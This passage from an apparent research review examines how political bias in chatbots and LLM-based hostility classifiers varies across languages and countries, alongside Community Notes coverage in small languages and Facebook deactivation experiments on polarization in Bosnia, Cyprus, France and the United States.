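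But Andreou and Sirivianos pooled ratings from all countries, so they can't tell whether the second divide is the same everywhere. It could be trust in institutions in one country and religion or region in another. Fitting the model separately in each country with enough ratings would help settle this.

### Languages with few raters

In many languages, the number of volunteers matters more than the number of lines of political disagreement. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes written in 79 languages between September 2024 and June 2025. More than 90 percent were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese or French. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note rated helpful, so readers of those languages saw none. India is one of the most active countries on X, but volunteers wrote only 391 notes in Hindi.

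A bridging system needs ratings from both sides, and a small community may not supply them. The median Greek note receives 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.76 percent of Greek notes and 10.85 percent of notes overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated the Greek rate as if Greek notes had the same distribution of ratings as notes in general, it rose to 11.68 percent. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment.

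The rule itself therefore doesn't seem to disadvantage small languages. The adjustment may overcorrect, though, because publishing a note can attract more ratings. The number of notes in a language doesn't fully explain its publication rate. Stewart and colleagues found that X published 24 percent of Serbian notes but only 6 percent of Polish ones, although there were three times as many Polish notes.

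X could publish notes in small languages after fewer favourable ratings, but that would make it easier for a small organized group to get its notes published. Andreou and Sirivianos instead recommend recruiting more raters and, where there are still too few raters, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging. The problem extends beyond X, since Meta has based its rating system on X's published algorithm.

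### What counts as neutral for a chatbot?

Developers of bridging systems need to know who disagrees with whom. Chatbot developers face a related problem, since they need to know which views a neutral chatbot should balance.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that "ChatGPT shouldn’t have political bias in any direction". According to the trade publication MediaPost, OpenAI tested conversations in US English in detail before looking at other regions, and its early results indicated that the main axes of bias were the same across regions. This finding would support using one evaluation method in many countries, but it would not show that the same views count as opposites, or as moderate, in each of them.

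Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of six models. The company wants Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) applies to the US midterms and other major elections around the world. Even-handedness is a sensible goal because it doesn't require a chatbot to find the exact political centre, but someone still has to choose the opposing viewpoints. In the United States, a Democratic and a Republican position are often enough. In Iraq, a chatbot could treat two views on taxes equally and still favour one side on religious authority.

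Researchers outside the companies usually give a chatbot a political questionnaire and see where its answers place it. The Political Compass Test, a popular website, uses 62 statements to calculate an economic position and a social one. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the test to eight open models from the Gemma and Qwen families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models scored as economically left and socially libertarian, but their positions changed with the instructions, the language and the answer format.

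The centre of this compass is also a doubtful definition of neutrality. Debevc and colleagues point out that it may not match the average opinion of any actual public. In their design, a model that picks answers at random ends up there on average, and its score of zero would look like moderation. The same problem arises when a researcher enters a zero for a party to which a question doesn't apply.

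Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, used statements from the same test in 33 languages and also found that a model's leaning changed with the language. They suggest that models pick up different political tendencies from text in different languages. Debevc and colleagues think the shifts they observed are mostly measurement drift, not distinct cultural reasoning. Translation errors can also change a statement's meaning. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that varied language and wording together and found that the effect of language depended on the question. A test in English is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will answer in Urdu, and a different score in Urdu could come from measurement drift or translation errors rather than different politics.

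### Questionnaires and real votes

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss candidates answer before elections. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the official summaries. One almost always refused. The other eight generally agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right.

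Some models' answers depended heavily on the language used. Across German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98 percent of the time, but a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50 percent of the time. Two models voted no on almost everything. Grok supported only 3 of the 48 proposals, and it rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, though it could look like balance on a left–right line.

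The referendum results may partly reflect information from the models' training data. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9 percent of the votes. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so its training data could have included many of the outcomes. The two tests also covered different proposals, and one offered four possible answers while the other offered two.

Models don't always look centrist when tested on real votes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. In all three countries, the models agreed more with left-wing and centrist parties than with conservative ones. Most of the models were small or older, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may partly explain why the Swiss result was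 different.

The Dutch results also show why placing models on one line can mislead. On economic policy, the models' votes placed them near the centre-left parties. On a scale from socially progressive to traditional, they were much closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats. Calling these models "left-wing" would therefore misdescribe their social votes, even though it fits their economic votes reasonably well.

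Even on a single line of political disagreement, the middle is in a different place in each country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the issues and parties of Sweden's 2026 election and found that their output tended toward the positions of the Social Democrats. Those positions are well to the left by American standards, but in Sweden they belong to the largest party. A Swedish conservative could still reasonably object that a chatbot should not lean toward any party.

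Developers could compare a chatbot with the public of each country instead of with the centre of a questionnaire. Ibrahim and colleagues designed their five scales so that anyone who answers the questions can get a score, and a companion paper uses them to place 94 language models among the world's publics. But even if a chatbot matched the average Swede on all five scales, its answers would still reflect political opinions and could be one-sided.

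## Can language models recognize political hostility across languages and countries?

A chatbot's political answers can shift with the language of the question, and a language model's ratings of posts can shift in the same way. A feed ranker that uses these ratings therefore adds a second possible source of measurement error. Even if political hostility means the same thing across countries, the model may rate equally hostile posts differently in two languages.

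The equivalent of differential item functioning here is a model giving different scores to two posts that local readers find equally hostile. Suppose a ranker scores posts for hostility from 0 to 10 and demotes any that get 6 or more. Swedish readers would give a Swedish post a 7, and Kenyan readers would give a Swahili post a 7. If the model doesn't recognize the Swahili nicknames for ethnic groups and scores Swahili posts two points too low, it gives the Swahili post a 5 and demotes only the Swedish one.

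The usual accuracy checks can miss this. A rank correlation, such as the .75 between GPT-4 and the American raters, stays the same if every score is two points too low. For yes-or-no labels, researchers mostly use the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hostile with the share of hostile posts that the model flags. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are hostile in each of two languages. In the first, the model flags 400 posts, of which 280 are hostile. In the second, it flags 225, of which 210 are hostile. The F1 score is .80 in both, but the estimated share of hostile posts is 40 percent in the first language and 22.5 percent in the second.

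### Hostile posts in 22 languages

*POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, with 110,650 texts in 22 languages from social media, news sites and older data sets. Native speakers labelled each text as polarized or not. A polarized text expresses negative attitudes toward an out-group or blind support for an in-group, for example through stereotypes or dehumanizing comparisons. This definition is broader than partisan animosity, because the group can also be ethnic, religious or sexual. Only about half of the polarized texts got the label "political".

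The teams for different languages collected and labelled texts differently. The Amharic texts are about the Tigray war, while the Bengali ones are YouTube comments on general topics. Some teams used language models to find more polarized texts before labelling began. Crowdworkers labelled the texts in some languages and trained native speakers labelled those in others, using guidelines translated from English and adapted to each culture. The share of polarized texts ranges from 11 percent in Hausa to 91 percent in Khmer, but these differences make it a poor measure of how hostile Nigerians or Cambodians are.

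The Swahili texts are about Kenyan elections, but the annotators labelled 3,721 of the 5,257 polarized ones as ethnic and only 279 as political. A model that detected only attacks on parties might miss most of the hostility in a Kenyan campaign.

*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on the data set. The competition attracted more than 1,000 participants, and 67 teams submitted final systems with a description. The table gives results for eight of the languages. Agreement between annotators is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "polarized" and "not polarized". The last column comes from the earlier article, which also tested seven language models given instructions but no labelled examples.

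| Language | Agreement between annotators | Share polarized | Best score in the competition | Best score without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | .64 | 50% | .93 | .82 |
| Nepali | .79 | 50% | .92 | .85 |
| Burmese | .13 | 58% | .89 | .78 |
| English | .39 | 37% | .83 | .80 |
| Spanish | .26 | 50% | .80 | .77 |
| Khmer | .83 | 91% | .77 | .13 |
| German | .10 | 48% | .76 | .74 |
| Italian | .39 | 44% | .73 | .75 |

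Systems did much worse at classifying the kind of polarization a text expressed, where the best English system scored .53. This is a problem for a ranker meant to target hostility between parties but not other disputes.

### Why German, Italian and Khmer scored low

Naseem and colleagues suggest that the models score low because they lack knowledge of local contexts. A lack of training data is an unlikely explanation, since models have seen enormous amounts of German and Italian text. One example that supports their view is a remark about getting a tan in the Turkish resort of Bodrum and not having to wait in line at the hospital, which all three annotators marked as polarized. The remark alludes to privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy, and a reader from elsewhere would probably miss the allusion. An analysis of errors in *POLAR* also found that models tended to overlook hostility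 unless a text named two opposing groups.

The German result has a simpler explanation. The annotators barely agreed with each other, so a model can't reliably predict their labels. An agreement of .10 means that two annotators gave the same answer for roughly 55 percent of texts, compared with about 50 percent by chance. One text labelled as polarized reads, in translation, "I don't think so, no. Migration is their core issue." Without the rest of the conversation, nobody can tell whether this is an insult or an observation about a party's programme.

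Low agreement among annotators doesn't always lead to low scores, though. Burmese annotators agreed almost as little as the German ones, yet the best Burmese system scored .89. Most of the Burmese texts came from an existing collection of hate speech, where a few telltale words may be enough to predict the label. The organizers' article lists Burmese among the languages with weak results, although the scores it reports for Burmese are among the highest.

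Poor agreement can't explain the Italian score either, because Italian annotators agreed as much as English ones. Naseem and colleagues also trained six small models on labelled texts in each language. In Chinese, the best of these scored .87 and beat every larger model that had seen no examples. In Italian, the best trained model scored only .61, while a model that had seen no examples reached .75. If the models mainly lacked local knowledge, thousands of locally labelled examples should have helped. The labels may instead be inconsistent across sources, because the Italian set combines newer posts with older collections on hate speech and on hostility toward gay and trans people.

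Khmer has the highest agreement but one of the lowest competition scores, partly because macro-F1 gives the 9 percent of texts that are not polarized as much weight as the other 91 percent. A system that labelled 93 percent of Khmer texts correctly could still score about .78 if it found only 60 percent of the non-polarized texts and was right about only 60 percent of the texts it labelled "not polarized".

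The untrained models did far worse, scoring between .09 and .13. Answering "polarized" every time would score .48, and answering "not polarized" every time would score .08, so the models must have missed nearly all the texts that the annotators called polarized. Naseem and colleagues attribute such failures to unusual scripts and scarce training data. But Burmese also has its own script and little training data, and the best untrained model scored .78 there. The Khmer annotators also put nearly three quarters of their polarized texts in the category "other", which covers topics such as economic class, technology and media, so they may have used a broader rule than annotators elsewhere. Their high agreement shows that they shared a rule, but not that German or Chinese annotators would have applied the same one.

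Missing local knowledge could therefore reasonably explain some errors, but the competition can't show that it is the main cause, because the texts, annotators and rules changed along with the language. Researchers could separate these causes by having annotators in every country label the same translated posts in addition to local ones. Like anchoring vignettes, the shared posts would show whether one country's annotators are stricter than another's.

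### Measuring hostility between European parties

Political scientists already use language models to compare hostility between parties in different European countries. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (Hartman and Törnberg, 2025) used a small version of GPT-4o to search 18 million tweets by members of 19 national parliaments for explicit attacks on or criticism of opponents, at a cost of $156. Governing parties attacked less than others, and the radical right attacked most.

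Hartman and Törnberg first compared the models' labels with those of human coders. On tweets from the 2018 US Senate elections, the best version agreed with the human labels more closely (.86) than the human coders had agreed with each other (.79). For Europe, they used Facebook posts from European Parliament campaigns in 11 countries, which one native speaker per country had coded under a stricter definition. F1 scores ranged from .87 in Hungary to .99 in Ireland, and they conclude that the model performs consistently across languages.

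These scores are less reassuring than they look, because they give more weight to the more common answer, and attacks were rare. In Ireland, the coder found two attacks in 508 posts. In Hungary, the model agreed with the coder on 88.6 percent of posts, but a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 88.9 percent. It is possible to work backwards from the published figures to the number of posts flagged:

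| Country | Attacks according to the coder | Posts the model flagged | Attacks the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 46 | about 42 | about 22 |
| Hungary | 148 | about 70 | about 32 |

The model's total nearly matches the coder's for Germany but is less than half the coder's for Hungary, so comparing the two countries using the model would greatly understate the difference that the coders found. These error rates don't carry over directly to the 18 million tweets, because Hartman and Törnberg used the broader definition for those, but six of the 16 languages in those tweets had no human labels to check the model against.

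Hartman and Törnberg suggest that Hungarian may be hard for language models because it is not an Indo-European language. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (Iakovlev, 2025), another study of hostility, suggests otherwise. Iakovlev used GPT-4o models to find every mention of a political actor in speeches from Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom and to rate the speaker's attitude toward that actor from −5 to +5. A human coder did the same for a sample of speeches from each country.

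Hungarian gave the best results. The model found 86 percent of all the valid mentions that either it or the coder identified, while the coder found 62 percent. In Italy and Britain, the coders found more than the model did, although according to the article's abstract the model matched or beat them in two of the three countries. The model's ratings differed from the coder's by an average of 0.85 points in Hungary and about 1.5 in the other two countries. A smaller model processed the British speeches, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Hungarian's first place suggests that the language itself is not the main obstacle. The Hungarian coder in the Facebook study may have had a broader idea of what counts as an attack, but with only one coder per country, there is no way to find out.

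Even when a model classifies posts well, the researcher must decide who counts as an opponent. t'Serstevens, Cerina and Peper (2025), in *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians*, had GPT-4o classify 25,129 tweets by 79 leading politicians as positive, neutral or negative. Checked against their own ratings of 500 tweets, the model scored .70 with Swedish instructions and .58 with English ones. They compared the number of negative tweets about opponents with the number of positive tweets about the politician's own side. The negative tweets were about 1.5 times as common as the positive ones when "own side" meant the party, but the two were about equally common when it meant the left or right bloc. Both calculations used the same labels, so a model that understood Swedish better would not settle which result describes Swedish politics.

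### Comparisons within a country

Some researchers avoid comparing raw scores between countries. *Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (Evkoski, Mozetič and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on parliamentary speeches to score the sentiment of debates in Denmark, France, Poland, Serbia, Spain and Ukraine. In every parliament, at least one side was more negative when it mentioned opponents than when it mentioned allies. The researchers declined to compare levels of negativity between parliaments because customs, time periods and the quality of the language tools differ. In this study, they checked by hand whether the software had matched names to the right politicians, but they did not check the sentiment scores.

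Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*, took a similar approach to a day of Twitter posts from nine countries. They used two classifiers that estimate how likely a reader is to find a post toxic. One didn't support Turkish, so the Turkish scores came from the other. They compared posts by toxicity ranking instead of raw score, since a shift that affects every post in a country equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Posts that mentioned someone from the other political side ranked as more toxic in all nine countries.

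This works only if the classifier treats both sides within a country alike. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a German case in which classifiers may not have done so. Four language models labelled comments under parties' TikTok videos as anti-immigrant or not. Each found a higher share of anti-immigrant comments under the Christian Democrats' videos than under those of the radical-right Alternative for Germany. Crowdworkers who labelled 5,000 comments found roughly equal shares for all parties. The article suggests that the Christian Democrats' videos attract debate about migration from both supporters and critics. If so, the models may have labelled some comments as anti-immigrant because they were about migration, not because they were hostile.

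The same experiment shows that a developer can easily shift scores by accident. When the researchers split the question they asked the models into two simpler ones, the share of comments labelled anti-immigrant fell by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party. The order of the parties stayed the same, but a ranker with a fixed threshold would have treated thousands of comments differently.

### Would stronger models solve the problem?

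The models in these studies are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so their errors don't show what current AI can do. The winning systems in the competition mostly used open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and Hartman and Törnberg used models from 2024. In the tests without examples, moving from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 27 billion raised the score from .25 to .74 in Amharic and from .41 to .76 in Urdu. Even stronger models would probably recognize more allusions like the one about Bodrum.

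The same change raised the Khmer score only from .11 to .13, which is consistent with the labels being the problem there. Newer models also brought little improvement on the parliamentary speeches, where Iakovlev found that two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 and MiniMax M2.7, performed about as well overall as the older GPT-4o models. A stronger model can learn what a Hungarian nickname means, but it can't determine how harsh a remark must be to count as hostile when the people labeling the data disagree.

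These data sets have labels for hostility, criticism or general negativity, but not for opposition to democratic rules. A calm call to ignore a court ruling might therefore fit none of the labels, however well the model understands the language.

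## Do remedies for polarization found in the United States work elsewhere?

A feed ranker has to recognize hostile posts and also change how readers feel, and the evidence that it can change feelings comes from the United States. Researchers have tested a blunter remedy in three other countries, where they asked people to leave Facebook for a while. These experiments show whether less exposure to Facebook has the same effect on hostility in different societies. They can't predict how a re-ranked feed would perform, because people who leave lose the friendly posts along with the hostile ones.

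### Leaving Facebook

In the best-known experiment, described in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three co-authors surveyed 2,897 people before the 2018 American midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a month. Issue polarization, which concerns people's opinions, fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarization, which concerns their dislike of each other, fell by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

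A much larger American experiment did not reproduce the effect on opinions. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) offered 27 percent of 19,857 Facebook users $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The confidence interval for issue polarization excluded any effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. That is roughly a year and a half of growth at the rate since 1978, about 0.021 a year.

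Allcott and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differed either because leaving Facebook matters less during a presidential campaign, which reaches people through many other channels, or because the studies asked about different issues. Leaving Facebook is not firmly established as a remedy even in the United States, so if it fails in another country, differences between the countries may not be the reason.

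| Experiment | Time off Facebook | Whom the hostility questions concerned | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | A month | The other party | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | A week | Other ethnic groups | Up 0.24 |
| United States, 2020 | Six weeks | The other party | Down 0.03, not significant after correction |
| France, 2022 | Several weeks | Parties, ideological camps and citizens of African origin | Close to zero |
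| Cyprus, published 2023 | Same design as in Bosnia | The other ethnic group | Not significant |

The effects are in standard deviations, and for Bosnia the figure is the fall in people's regard for other ethnic groups.

### A surprise in Bosnia

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked Bosnians to leave Facebook from 7 to 14 July 2019. That week includes the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. People who left Facebook felt colder toward other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected that avoiding the online arguments would make them feel warmer.

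The estimate's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.45 standard deviations, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Only 353 people finished the study. After learning which group they were in, 35 percent of those told to leave Facebook dropped out before taking part, compared with 25 percent of those told to stay. The two groups still looked similar on the characteristics the researchers had measured, but the people who refused to leave may have differed in other ways. Bosniaks were also overrepresented, at 59 percent of the sample, while Serbs made up only 16 percent, about half their share of the population, so the result mostly describes how Bosniaks felt during a week of mourning for Bosniak victims.

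Asimovic and colleagues propose an explanation based on contact between groups, which a review of 515 studies had linked to lower prejudice. Many Bosnian towns are now dominated by one group, so their residents may meet members of other groups mainly online. Participants who left Facebook reported spending more time with friends and family. In a town dominated by one group, they would have discussed the war with people who shared their side's memories and would no longer have seen posts by acquaintances from other groups.

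To check this, the researchers used census data to split the participants' towns into a more ethnically mixed half and a less mixed half. In the less mixed towns, people who left Facebook had clearly lower regard for other groups, but in the more mixed towns, leaving had no detectable effect. The pattern held with three indexes of diversity and when they treated diversity as a continuous scale.

That is encouraging for the contact explanation but far from conclusive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result, and each half contained only about 175 people. The three indexes come from the same census, so their agreement adds little evidence. Less mixed towns may also differ from mixed ones in size, wartime history or which group forms the majority, and any of these could explain the pattern. A more direct test used the Facebook friend lists of 134 participants. Leaving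 Facebook seemed to do more harm to people whose online friends were more diverse, as the explanation predicts, but the estimate was too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

A town's history may matter as well as its present population. *The enduring power of social context*, using a survey of Bosniaks and Serbs from 2003 and 2004, links greater opportunities for contact before the war to stronger effects of contact after it. Two towns that look equally homogeneous in a recent census could therefore respond differently to contact.

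Another possible explanation is that Facebook was full of messages of reconciliation that week. But the researchers looked at the country's leading news pages on Facebook and found mostly articles that emphasized divisions. If Facebook helped, it was probably through people's own connections rather than the news.

### Cyprus and France

The same team repeated the experiment in Cyprus, where Greek and Turkish Cypriots have lived largely apart for decades. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) found no significant overall effect on attitudes toward the other group. The effect again depended on the diversity of people's offline surroundings, but only in the 2021 part of the sample.

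The contact explanation might predict a weaker result in Cyprus. Bosnia's three main groups understand each other's languages, while most Greek and Turkish Cypriots can't easily read each other's posts, so Cypriots would lose less contact with the other group by leaving Facebook. The Cypriot result is therefore less evidence against the explanation. But the explanation can easily fit either outcome, which is a reason to measure directly whom participants talk to.

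The American and Bosnian experiments are hard to compare directly because they measured different constructs. The Americans rated supporters of a rival party, and the Bosnians rated ethnic groups that their own group had fought in a war. People choose a party but are usually born into an ethnic group, and posts about the two may differ in tone. The experiments also differed in length and timing. Nobody can tell from these two studies whether the country, the construct or the week of mourning produced the different results.

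A French experiment separates some of these possibilities by asking the same people about political groups and groups defined by immigrant background. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,246 Facebook users during the 2022 presidential election and offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts. Participants rated their preferred party, the party they liked least, and opposing ideological camps. They also rated citizens with no immigrant background and citizens whose families came from North Africa or elsewhere in Africa.

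In France, there was no sign that leaving Facebook made people friendlier to rival parties or colder to other ethnic groups. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect by between about 7 to 1 and 17 to 1.

Poor compliance may have weakened the test. In a survey halfway through, only 35 to 38 percent of those told to leave Facebook said they had not looked at their feed at all. However, the polling firm was checking that accounts were inactive, and some people may have misunderstood the question. The participants who left became slightly happier and less informed about politics, as in earlier studies, so the treatment had some effect. But the null result from France in 2022 can't settle what happened in Bosnia, where people were remembering a genocide.

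Arceneaux and colleagues also pooled the available deactivation experiments and estimated an average effect on polarization of about zero. That average could mislead a company choosing one worldwide policy. If leaving Facebook lowered hostility by 0.1 standard deviations in one country and raised it by the same amount in another, the average would still be zero.

### One user or a whole platform

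In these experiments, participants left Facebook while most of their friends stayed. Felton (2026) argues that such randomized trials estimate the effect of a local change, whereas critics of social media are concerned with a global change that also alters a person's social surroundings. If everyone in a town left Facebook, people might organize their social lives differently, and newspapers might cover different stories.

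The gap between the results of a trial on individuals and those of a platform-wide change probably depends on the country. According to figures that Asimovic and colleagues cite, Facebook had 99 percent of the social media market in Bosnia and 51 percent in the United States. A change to Facebook's ranking would affect almost all social media use in Bosnia at once, but a smaller share of it in the United States. The gap could therefore be wider in Bosnia, though nobody knows in which direction the results would differ.

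### Twenty-three countries at once

Running the same experiment in many countries can show whether its effects vary between them. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The researchers ask participants to cut their time on social media for two weeks and measure their attitudes toward other groups, the hostility they see online, their knowledge of the news and their well-being. Hundreds of local collaborators help adapt the materials. *Nature* accepted the study in principle before the main data collection, which makes disappointing results less likely to go unpublished.

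The team had run pilots with 894 people in three countries. It removed the results from the public version of the plan because it intends to ask academics and others to predict the full study's outcome. Data collection was due to continue throughout 2026, and the team had published no results by early December.

The experiment should give a good estimate of the average effect but rough estimates for single countries. Eight thousand people divided among 23 countries is about 350 per country, about the size of the Bosnian study. If the new study is about as precise per person, each country's confidence interval will extend about 0.2 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The American effects on affective polarization were between 0.03 and 0.06. Pooling all the countries would shrink the interval to about 0.04 either side, which is still barely narrow enough to detect an effect of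 American size.

Rathje and colleagues also plan to explore whether effects vary with a country's income, inequality and democracy. Rich countries are more often democratic, so with only 23 countries it will be hard to tell which of these characteristics matters. Comparing effect sizes between countries requires metric invariance.

### Correcting what people believe about their opponents

One American remedy, correcting people's beliefs about what their opponents think, has worked in a test across many countries. An American study had found that Democrats and Republicans overestimate how much the other party objects to their own party's actions. Telling people what their opponents really thought made them less likely to believe that those opponents were motivated by a wish to obstruct. In *The general fault in our fault lines* (2021), Kai Ruggeri and a large team repeated two of the experiments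 with 10,207 people in 26 countries. They found both the mistaken beliefs and the benefit of correcting them broadly across the sample.

The design suits constructs that may not travel between countries. The team used a political or social division that mattered in each country, instead of asking about two parties everywhere. They also made each comparison within one country, so differences in how people in different countries use a scale could not produce the effect.

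However, the outcome was what people thought motivated the other group, which is narrower than affective polarization. Someone can stop suspecting opponents of sabotage without liking them any better. The treatment also depends on people being too pessimistic about the other group. In a country where one group really wants to exclude another from power, telling people the truth would not reassure them.

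Brief messages may also work less well in daily life than in a survey. In the French experiment, some participants who left Facebook received four messages over the two weeks between the rounds of voting, including one encouraging civility and one about checking information. The messages did not reduce affective polarization. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that studies that found such messages effective usually measured their effects immediately. They also can't rule out that their own messages were poor.

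### Changing feeds outside the United States

The published trials that re-rank feeds to lower affective polarization all seem to have taken place in the United States. Aarushi Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* reports a related experiment in India that had a different purpose. It replaced the personalized ranking on a short-video platform with a random selection of posts. Users saw 27 percent less toxic content, mainly because those most interested in it spent less time on the platform. When these users did see toxic posts, they engaged with them more.

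A random feed is much cruder than one that demotes hostile posts, and less exposure to toxic content does not show that people feel warmer toward rival parties or religious groups. The Indian result does show that a trial of a new ranker would need to track whether the most hostile users go elsewhere, because if they do, the platform's own data will look better even though the users have not changed.

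### Where online hostility comes from

How much a ranker can help also depends on how much hostility there is to demote. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries on six continents. People in less democratic and less economically equal countries reported more hostility online. In every country, the people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they scored higher on a desire for status.

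Dolan (2026), in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, reports that participants said how often in the past 30 days they had seen content that ridiculed, cursed at, humiliated or harassed people like them, and how often they had behaved in these ways themselves. According to Bor, the United States was fairly typical of countries with high economic inequality.

These are self-reports, and the same insult may seem worse in one country than in another. The researchers ran several checks with 4,294 Americans. One used a dice game to look for dishonest answers, and another tested whether seeing a lot of hostility makes people report less of it. Neither found a serious problem. But checks on Americans can't show whether people in an authoritarian country answer the same way, which matters because the study compares countries partly on democracy.

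The survey is also observational, so it can't show that inequality or weak democracy causes online hostility. Bor and colleagues suggest that less democratic societies contain more young men and more people strongly motivated by status, two groups that are more hostile on average. Hostile online debate could also be weakening democracy.

These findings suggest that a ranker that demotes hostile posts might have a larger effect in countries with more of them than in the United States, because it would change more of what users see. But if the people who post them are also hostile face to face and compete for status in an unequal society, changing the feed would address less of the problem. Only an experiment in such countries could determine which consideration matters more.

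### Does less hostility protect democracy?

Much of the interest in reducing partisan animosity comes from the hope that doing so will also protect democracy. International comparisons make this seem reasonable. Yunus Emre Orhan's *The relationship between affective polarization and democratic backsliding* (2022) found that affective polarization was correlated across 53 countries with backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, often by an elected government.

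Such a correlation could arise because hostile voters excuse their own side for breaking the rules. It could also arise because governments that break the rules make their opponents angry, as Gessler and Wunsch argue happened in Hungary. A third factor, such as an economic crisis or a leader who attacks both the courts and the opposition, could produce both the hostility and the rule-breaking.

Experiments can test the first possibility separately by changing hostility and measuring whether support for democracy changes too. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood did this in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023). They had Americans play a game involving money with a supposed supporter of the other party, who was either generous or selfish. The game changed participants' feelings toward that party, but the researchers found no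 evidence that it affected their support for democratic norms, their support for bipartisanship or their willingness to hold their own party's politicians to account.

In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2023), Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested three treatments on a total of 8,385 Americans. One corrected false beliefs about the other party's supporters, another reminded people of friendships across party lines, and the third showed politicians from the two parties getting along. All three reliably reduced affective polarization, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that any of them reduced support for undemocratic candidates or partisan violence.

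Anti-democratic attitudes can still change. In Voelkel's later megastudy, the source of the feed rankers' eight variables, many treatments reduced partisan animosity and several reduced support for undemocratic practices, but the best treatments for each were different. Stories about likeable people with opposing views were among the most effective against animosity. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when researchers corrected false beliefs about rival partisans' views or warned people about what happens when a democracy collapses. A developer who wants to strengthen support for democratic rules should therefore probably target that support directly rather than animosity.

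Orhan's correlation could still be meaningful despite the experiments, because a small effect on individuals could be hard to detect in a trial and still add up over decades. Suppose each degree of lost warmth toward the other party raised support for undemocratic practices by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. A feed that made people two degrees warmer would lower that support by 0.2 points, which few trials could detect. The fall of some 15 degrees in Americans' ratings of the other party between 1988 and 2008 would have raised support by 1.5 points. But with a link that weak, the feed would do very little for democracy.

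Hostility could harm democracy without changing what voters say about democratic rules. Politicians who expect their supporters to hate the other side may take more risks with the courts or the electoral system, and parties may refuse to cooperate even in a crisis. An experiment that changes the feelings of a few thousand scattered individuals gives politicians no reason to behave differently, so it can't test whether hostility harms democracy in this way.

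All the experiments on whether warmer feelings toward the other party change people's commitment to democracy were American. The result might differ in a country like Hungary, where opposition voters who valued liberal democracy more felt colder toward Fidesz supporters. A treatment that warmed their feelings might leave their commitment to democracy unchanged, as in the American studies, or it might make them more willing to accept a government that was dismantling democracy. Researchers would need to measure both attitudes in the same Hungarian experiment to find out.

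## What could go wrong if such a system were used worldwide, and how could it be checked?

No platform is known to rank posts worldwide by partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, so there is no direct evidence of how such a system would fail. But some likely failures follow from simple arithmetic, and existing moderation and ranking systems have already produced similar failures.

### One cut-off in two countries

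Suppose a platform scores posts with the eight prompts that Jia and colleagues wrote, whose totals run from 8 to 24. In the country where the developers tested the system, the scores form a bell curve with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2. The platform demotes every post that scores above 14, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.7 percent of posts.

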